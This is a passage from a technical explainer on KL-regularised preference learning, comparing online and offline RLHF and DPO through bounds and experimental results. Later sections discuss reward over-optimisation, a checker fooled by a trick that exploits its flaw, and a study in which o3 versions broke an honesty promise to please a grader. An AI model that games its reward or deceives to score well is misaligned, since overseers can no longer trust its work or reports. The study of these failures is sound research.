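Fresh ratings and a fixed dataset both reach the 1/ε rate, but coverage enters the bound differently in each setting. The next table omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | What has to hold | Ratings for a gap of ε | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | π_0 covers every response | η²D² + η/ε | Ratings of π_0's responses, then of one updated policy's |
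| KL-UCB | The eluder dimension d_E is small | ηd_E/ε | A new rating every round |
| Fixed dataset, with pessimism | π_0 covers the best policy | ηD²_π*/ε | Ratings of π_0's responses |
| Fixed dataset, without pessimism | The data resemble π_0's responses | ηe^(2η)/ε | Comparisons of π_0's responses |
| Fixed dataset, any method | (lower bound) | At least ηC^π*/ε in the worst case | Ratings of π_0's responses |

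A second stage of ratings turns coverage from a factor into a separate term, but that term uses the more demanding coefficient D². For the running example and its one-in-a-million variant, the formulas give:

| Probability of C under π_0 | η | Target ε | Two stages | Fixed dataset with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.01 | 560 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.0001 | 40,000 | 212,000 |
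| 1 in a million | 4 | 0.01 | 16 million | 2,800 |
| 1 in a million | 80 | 0.01 | 6.4 billion | 8 billion |
| 1 in a million | 80 | 0.0001 | 6.4 billion | 800 billion |

The fixed dataset appears to be far better in the third row because of a weakness in the two-stage proof, which requires an accurate reward for C even though C barely matters at η = 4. Being able to collect fresh ratings can't make the problem harder, since the developer can always sample from π_0 again.

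In the last row, which combines a weak penalty, a rare but excellent response and a demanding target, the fixed dataset needs over a hundred times as many ratings as fresh data does. Both options need too many ratings to be practical, so a developer in this position would need deliberate exploration, as in KL-UCB.

Including the constants changes the comparison again. With η = 4, ε = 0.01 and a logarithm of 10, the pessimistic bound guarantees success after about 1.8 million ratings, compared with 9.6 million for two stages. The proof for the fixed dataset doesn't include the factor of e⁴ that appears in the two-stage proof.

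### Why DPO needs better coverage

The offline bounds assume a separate reward model and an exact planning step. DPO skips both and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Song and colleagues show that training this way requires global coverage, meaning that π_0 must give every possible response a reasonable probability.

Suppose π_0 gives A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never, so the comparisons involve only A and B. At η = 4, the best policy is (0.40, 0.60, 0). The DPO loss depends only on how the odds of A against B have changed, so shrinking both of π_0's probabilities by a third, to give (0.27, 0.40, 0.33), leaves the loss unchanged from its value at π_0. The loss doesn't penalise this policy for giving C a third of the time, but its KL divergence from π_0 is infinite, so J is minus infinity. If π_0 instead gave C one time in a million, the divergence would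 be about 4.0 and the penalty would lower J by about 1.0, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

The proof by Song and colleagues holds without this freedom to rescale. Even if the rewards implied by the policy must match the true rewards of A and B almost exactly, the small remaining error can let the policy give C some probability. They prove the same failure for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits the difference in log ratios to a fixed target.

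A separate reward model prevents this in two ways. The developer can clip its outputs to a known range, whereas the reward implied by a policy has no natural limit. The KL penalty also applies to responses sampled from the current policy, so it takes effect when the policy starts to produce C. In DPO, the penalty acts only on responses in the dataset. With clipped rewards, the policy stays within a certain KL divergence of π_0, so local coverage within that distance is enough.

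In this result, "online" means only that the policy generates fresh responses. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them, and nobody collects new feedback as they would in the bandit theory. The theorem bounds the gap by a coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square reward error, so it gives the older 1/ε² rate.

DPO can still do well on responses it has never seen if the model generalises correctly. Suppose raters preferred B, which has two worked examples, to A, which has none. A model that learns "more worked examples are better" will raise the probability of C, which has five. At η = 20, the best policy gives C 99% of the time, so the probabilities of both A and B should fall. Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain why DPO often makes the preferred responses in its dataset less likely.

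HyPO addresses poor coverage by keeping the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adding a KL penalty computed on fresh responses, which need no labels. In summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced the KL divergence from π_0 from 69 to 49. PPO, which uses a separate reward model, still had a higher win rate. So part of DPO's disadvantage comes from its weak control over unseen responses, and a developer can reduce that part without collecting new ratings.

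### Early experiments with language models

Most experiments on this question, like the theorem of Song and colleagues, involve fresh responses but no fresh human feedback. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* to isolate the effect of fresh responses. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public comparison datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

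The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these comparisons with IPO. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on the same comparisons. It then sampled pairs of responses from the current policy, used the preference model to label the better response in each pair, and trained the policy with the same IPO loss. Both methods therefore started from the same preference data.

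As training moved the policy away from the starting model, its win rate first rose and then fell under both methods. The online method reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the online data, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on general chat |
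| The offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Measure how often each policy ranks a fixed pair correctly | Offline policies ranked pairs better but wrote worse responses |
| The loss function is at fault | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
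| The policies are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test conflicts with the bandit model, in which the order of the ratings makes no difference because the learner fits one reward function to all of them and plans exactly. Training on the same data in the original order reproduced the online result, but training on them in random order mostly didn't. A likely reason is that gradient training is a poor substitute for the planning oracle. It improves a policy most reliably with responses that the policy currently produces. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses only have to be fairly recent.

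Data close to the starting model did help offline training. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later, stronger policies. This also explains the poor result with high-quality responses, which were very different from what the untrained policy would write.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an open recipe for training in rounds. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with π_0 as the fixed reference. Fresh human feedback was too expensive, so they relied on a reward model trained on a broad mixture of public comparisons.

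| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 |
| DPO in three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 |

All three tests use a language model to judge chat quality. On tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, the two DPO models scored within about 1.5 points of each other.

### More recent experiments

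*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by a team at Meta and New York University, varies how fresh the responses are. One copy of the model writes responses, another trains on them, and the first receives the latest weights every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when the first copy is never updated, and semi-online in between. All runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

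An automatic checker marked each mathematics answer correct or incorrect, and a reward model scored the chat responses. DPO turned these absolute scores into pairs, while GRPO used them directly. The chat results below use GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Math500 (% correct) | NuminaMath (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
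| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained roughly half as much as online DPO in mathematics, and less than half as much in chat. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 steps was enough to recover the whole difference. In chat, updating it every 100 steps made training unstable, and updating it every 10 steps recovered only part of the gain on Arena-Hard.

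The checker's scores are the closest thing in these experiments to fresh absolute ratings. The chat results are harder to interpret because the reward model favoured long answers. Responses grew longer during online training, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version to keep. Training on chat alone also reduced the model's score on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas the model trained on both tasks together scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

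Studies from 2026 suggest that much of the online advantage depends on the reward model. Iterative DPO uses a separate preference model to label new responses, while ordinary DPO has none. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found in controlled experiments that this model is a key reason for iterative DPO's better results. The paper's method trains a preference model, then trains the policy offline on that model's predicted probabilities instead of win/loss labels.

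Training on fresh responses can also work worse than training on a fixed set when a reward model labels them. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO with the same reward model. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. The paper attributes this to reward over-optimisation, which online training makes worse with every update. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses. In the bandit model, fresh ratings would correct this failure by lowering R̂ for the responses that the reward model overrates.

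These comparisons show that fresh responses help when the judge is reliable, but they don't measure how much fresh human judgement adds, because none of them collected new human ratings during training. The theoretical case for fresh judgement has become stronger. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO with fresh comparisons converges quickly once each batch exceeds a threshold set by coverage. Any method that uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach a reward error of ε, where C is a coverage coefficient. This need not conflict with the 1/ε results above, because the gap in J is proportional to the square of the reward error. A rate of 1/ε² for a reward error of ε is therefore the same as a rate of 1/ε for a gap of ε.

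### Choosing a schedule

How often a developer can collect fresh feedback depends mostly on whether it comes from software or people. A checker or a reward model can score a response in seconds, so computing power sets the limit. People need instructions, quality checks and time. The chat experiments at Meta ran for up to 1,500 training steps. At that length, fully online training with human raters would require 1,500 rounds of labelling, and s = 10 would require 150. Dong and colleagues used three rounds, and the two-stage theory requires only one after the first.

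A few large batches therefore seem the sensible default with human raters. Within each round, a reward model can score fresh responses while the policy trains, and the next round of human ratings corrects the reward model. Semi-online schedules also save time when there are no human raters. With s = 10, the writing copy can produce the responses for ten training steps in parallel, instead of waiting for new weights after each step.

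Safety can favour a fixed dataset, because exploration deliberately shows people responses of uncertain quality. That is usually acceptable with paid raters who know what to expect, but much less so with patients or customers. A developer can reduce the risk by screening responses before raters see them, but the reward model then learns nothing about the responses that were screened out. Cost can also favour a fixed dataset. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to answer online reviews, used historical data because collecting feedback through live users was too expensive.

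Old ratings remain useful in either case. The loop Dong and colleagues describe is hybrid, so it can start from any existing dataset. The old responses may come from another model, but then the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the data. Hao and colleagues allow for this but show that the dataset has to cover every response π_0 can give wherever the best policy might go. A dataset of another model's answers can easily fall short of that. If it does, paying raters to judge some of π_0's own responses is probably better than buying more of the same data.

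*OffSeeker* (2026) shows that a fixed dataset can be useful when online training takes a lot of computing. The team trained research agents, which search for information over many steps, so each fresh attempt is computationally demanding. The fine-tuned starting model made several attempts at each task. The team paired the two best with the two worst and trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The results of Tang and colleagues support this use of data from the model being trained.

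*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that fresh sampling is also limited by what the model produces. If π_0 almost never gives a good response, a dataset of good responses written by people may help more than fresh samples.

A fixed dataset is enough when the final policy mostly gives responses like those that people have already rated. The developer can check this after planning, because the probability of any response a language model writes can be computed. In the example at η = 4, the learned policy makes C 2.4 times as likely as π_0 did, so the forty ratings are still quite informative about it. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. After a shift that large, the old ratings help to judge the new responses only if the reward model generalises. A small batch of fresh ratings can test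 whether it does. If R̂ predicts them about as well as it predicts held-out ratings of π_0's responses, the developer can stop collecting. If its errors are much larger, the developer can use the fresh ratings to start the second stage.

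## Judging the result: what the guarantee measures and where it fails

A policy with a suboptimality gap of zero matches π*, the best policy under the penalty, but π* doesn't always give the best response. In the running example at η = 4, π* gives the best response, C, only 37% of the time, so its expected rating is 0.651, compared with 0.9 for C.

| Policy | Gap at η = 4 | Expected reward | Reward lost compared with always giving C |
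|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.064 | 0.510 | 0.390 |
| Policy from the first forty ratings | 0.010 | 0.608 | 0.292 |
| Best penalised policy, π* | 0 | 0.651 | 0.249 |
| Always C | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0 |

Judged by the gap, always answering C is the worst of these policies. Judged by reward, it is the best.

Ordinary regret leaves out the penalty and sums the last column over all rounds. A learner that used π* for 1,000 rounds would have a regularised regret of zero and an ordinary regret of 249. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may therefore do poorly on ordinary regret.

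The KL penalty can lower the expected reward of π* by only a limited amount. Suppose the best response has probability p under π_0. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from π_0, and its J is no higher than that of π*. The expected reward of π* is therefore at most (1/η) log(1/p) below the best possible. For C, this limit is 0.576 at η = 4 and 0.115 at η = 20, and the actual shortfalls are 0.249 and 0.002.

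### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that many applications use a reward model only to pick one response, so they don't need a policy with exactly the right probabilities. Kang's measure, temperature-zero regret, compares the truly best response a* with the response â that has the highest fitted reward:

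E[R*(x, a*) − R*(x, â)].

After the first forty ratings, R̂ already ranks C first, so this regret is zero. Different random ratings might have put B first. The next table shows averages over such datasets, assuming normally distributed errors with σ = 0.25.

| Ratings from π_0 | Chance of ranking B above C | Average temperature-zero regret | Average gap at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.9% | 0.0057 | 0.0107 |
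| 80 | 0.17% | 0.0005 | 0.0053 |
| 160 | 0.002% | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

Each doubling of the ratings halves the gap but divides the temperature-zero regret by more than ten.

Kang proves the same pattern for comparisons. With n comparisons of π_0's responses, the expected regret is at most a constant times e^(−cn), so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons rather than 1/ε. If the learner collects comparisons online, with greedy sampling and no bonus, the total regret stays below a fixed number regardless of the number of rounds.

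The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward function, and that every function in the class scores one response to each prompt above all others by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, a function that picks wrong responses fits the comparisons worse than the true one by at least some fixed amount γ. The chance that noise obscures this difference falls exponentially with n.

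The proof shows that γ is positive but gives no formula for it. If rewards stay within 1 of their average and γ = 0.01, reducing the offline bound by a factor of e takes about 9 million comparisons. The online bound also contains a factor of e^(8η), which is about 8 × 10¹³ at η = 4. This factor doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it is far too large for the bound to be informative.

### Whether language has a fixed margin

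Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably notice small differences in reward, so only larger differences matter. This justifies accepting a nearly best response, but it doesn't justify assuming that none exists. Changing one word in a long answer often makes no noticeable difference to its quality. When a checker marks answers correct or incorrect, all correct answers tie for best and the margin is zero.

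*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of prompts with several equally valid answers. A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one, by a margin larger than the spread among the valid answers' scores.

Tied scores are weaker evidence because a coarse scale can produce them. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, language-model judges restricted to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% of pairs, while reward models with decimal scores tied far less often. *IRPM* (2026) describes a judge that tied on 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores per response removed most of these ties, and the paper suggests the rest were genuinely ambiguous.

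Even without exact ties, the best response is unlikely to beat the second best by a fixed margin on every prompt. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that optimising a learned reward resembles picking the largest of many independent draws from a normal distribution. With 8,192 draws, the largest exceeds the second largest by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, but on about 4% of prompts the difference would be less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

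The margins affect how fast the regret falls. If the fitted rewards are typically off by s, the learner makes most of its mistakes on prompts where the margin is below about s. Normally, the share of such prompts is proportional to s, and each mistake loses about s in reward, so the regret is proportional to s². Since s shrinks like 1/√n, the regret falls like 1/n, which is no faster than the regularised gap. If nearly every prompt had a margin of about s, the regret would fall only like 1/√n.

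Kang's simulation shows how demanding the condition is, even with only six responses and 20,000 possible prompts. The code generated random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The first 46 failed, and the 47th had a minimum margin of 0.27. On that problem, the online learner's temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. With up to 1,000 offline comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than 1/n did. The fitted class still broke the assumption because it included a function that ties all six responses.

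A weaker claim doesn't need the margin. For a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one, the chance that the fitted function loses more than a chosen amount δ on average still falls exponentially with n. This supports using a reward model to find a good response, but doesn't show that it quickly finds the best one.

### When no candidate function is right

Realisability fails if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure the problem by ζ. This is the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the function in the class that comes closest to R*. Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to every bonus, and its regret is of order

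η · [d_E · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The first term is the earlier KL-UCB bound, and its average per round shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second term leaves an error of order ηζ² in every round, which more ratings do not reduce. For ζ = 0.05, ηζ² is 0.01 at η = 4 and 0.2 at η = 80, so an imperfect reward model does more harm when η is large and the KL penalty is therefore weak.

Because ζ is a worst case, it can greatly overstate the damage. The linear model predicts reward from the number of worked examples. Suppose a response with ten examples has a reward of only 0.2. Even the best line is then off by 0.3 somewhere, so ηζ² is 0.36 at η = 4, although the starting model's gap is only 0.064. The bound is the same even if no policy ever gives the response with ten examples. Hong and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a measure based on the policy's own responses.

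A developer can recognise this failure when the error on held-out ratings stops falling but is still larger than the raters' noise, which the developer can measure by collecting repeated ratings of the same response. The remedy is a larger reward model or a better model to initialise it from. The algorithm also needs to know ζ. If ζ is unknown, the developer can run versions of the algorithm with different guesses and use a selection procedure to choose among them, with some extra overhead.

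### When optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

Reward over-optimisation can happen without any broken assumption, because the bounds promise a small gap only after enough ratings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised policies against these, and scored the results with the gold model. With d = √KL(π‖π_0), the gain in gold reward followed

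- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for PPO.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The team chose the formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from π_0, but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Realisability probably failed too, because every fitted reward model was smaller than the gold one.

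Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for overoptimization in PPO also describes DPO and similar methods.

Aouad and colleagues later measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts a maximum gain of about

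σ√(2 · min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons doubles it and raises the maximum gain by 40%.

For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment clearly rules out growth proportional to √M or M, but barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M.

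This slow growth doesn't contradict the 1/ε rate. The bandit bounds hold η and the reward class fixed and describe how quickly a learner approaches the best penalised policy. Aouad and colleagues ask how high the reward can go when there are almost unlimited responses to try and rating one response gives no information about the others. More data then helps mainly by adding candidates, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

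Fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation but does not end it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, again with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence, but gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling the data from all rounds and restarting each round from the supervised model worked best, which is consistent with the two-stage algorithm's use of old ratings and a fixed π_0.

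Another remedy is pessimism. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a worst-case reward that equals the mean minus ηs²/2 if the uncertainty is normally distributed with standard deviation s and the same η controls both penalties. After the forty ratings, this would take 0.03 off C at η = 4 and 0.16 at η = 20. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic resisted over-optimisation even without a KL penalty.

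### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty gives much less protection if the reward model occasionally produces extremely large scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0. They prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high fitted reward while staying arbitrarily close to π_0. The true reward of these policies need not improve.

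Such a policy gives extreme responses very rarely. To raise the average reward by about 1, it can give responses with rewards above t with probability 1/t. The cost depends on how rare those responses already are under π_0:

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if π_0 exceeds t with probability 1/t² | KL if π_0 exceeds t with probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
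| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the same gain in fitted reward requires almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy formula is also undefined, because the normalising sum Z is infinite for every η.

This case breaks the assumption of bounded rewards. Clipping R̂ to the range of the ratings restores it, although ordinary over-optimisation can still happen.

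Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

The tested reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary responses. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only modest ones, and these were extremely unlikely under the starting model. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 for a reward gain of about 0.02.

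Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same responses. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising.

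Their remedy is a penalty based on the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π_0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)]^α,

which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. The order-2 version leads to the same form of policy as the χ² penalty. Higher orders made training more stable, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty limits how far the fitted reward can rise. It doesn't make the fitted reward correct.

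### When raters share a mistake

The theory defines R* as the expected rating, so the measured gap excludes any error that all raters make. Suppose answer C is persuasive but wrong, and raters give it 0.9 on average when it is really worth 0.2. The starting model's responses are really worth 0.440 on average. The policy learned from the first forty ratings does about as well, but the policy learned from unlimited ratings averages only 0.393, even though its measured gap is zero.

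Checkers can make the same kind of mistake. If a checker accepts both correct solutions and a trick that exploits a flaw in it, the penalised policy keeps the two in the same relative proportions as π_0. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example in which training without a penalty happened to favour the correct solutions. A strong penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

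Models may also learn to seek the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

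| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is a high score can behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. They then have the same J, so a small gap doesn't distinguish them. The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is in released models, which have had safety training.

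To find shared mistakes, a developer needs independent evidence, such as reviews by specialists with more time, hidden tests, or later information about whether the answer worked.

### When raters or prompts change between rounds

Pooling old and new ratings assumes that R* stays fixed. Suppose C's true reward drops from 0.9 to 0.5 after the first batch because the answer has gone out of date. If the second batch has ten ratings of C, pooling them with the original four gives an average of about 0.61, and more ratings in the same proportions won't bring it closer to 0.5. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) notes that standard preference training treats such changes as label noise.

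As with drifting standards, the developer can re-rate some old responses and, if the scores have shifted, give recent ratings more weight.

A change in the mix of prompts breaks a different assumption, that every round draws prompts from the same distribution. The gap on each prompt is never negative, so if no prompt becomes more than k times as common, the average gap grows by at most a factor of k. But k can be large. If legal questions go from 1% to 20% of prompts, errors on them count twenty times as much. There is no such limit for prompts that never appeared in training. Reporting results by prompt type reveals these errors, and collecting ratings on the new mix corrects them.

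### Checks to run

1. **Compare R̂ with fresh ratings of the current policy's responses.** After the first forty ratings in the example, R̂ predicts an average reward of 0.575 for the new policy, and the true average is 0.608. With 100 fresh ratings, the typical error is about 0.026, which could hide this difference. With 400, it is 0.013. A prediction well above the fresh ratings suggests over-optimisation. Accuracy on old data is a poor substitute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before scoring and do better on validation tasks, but often lose that advantage when developers train policies with them.

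2. **Plot reward against KL divergence.** The plot should show both R̂ and fresh ratings for several values of η or several points in training. If R̂ keeps rising while the fresh ratings level off or fall, the developer should choose a policy from before the turn. The averages can still hide problems, so the spread of scores matters too. Wolf and colleagues found growing differences between the fitted and gold reward distributions at high KL divergence, which the average scores did not show.

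3. **Look for errors on rarely sampled responses.** A response that appears 1% of the time and has an error of 0.5 shifts the average by only 0.005. The developer should therefore deliberately rate responses with a very high R̂ and those whose probability has risen most since π_0. These ratings need separate reporting, because they don't represent typical output.

4. **Ask a second group of raters.** They should score the same responses without seeing the first group's scores, and ideally have different training, more time or better tools. Consistent differences on one type of response suggest that at least one group is biased. Agreement is less conclusive, since both groups may make the same mistake.

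5. **Compare the policy with best-of-n from π_0.** Best-of-n uses the same R̂ but needs no policy training. Gao and colleagues found that it used much less KL divergence than PPO, so it is fairer to compare the two at equal R̂. If best-of-n gets better fresh ratings there, the problem probably lies in the policy training. If fresh ratings fall for both methods as R̂ rises, the reward model is the more likely cause.
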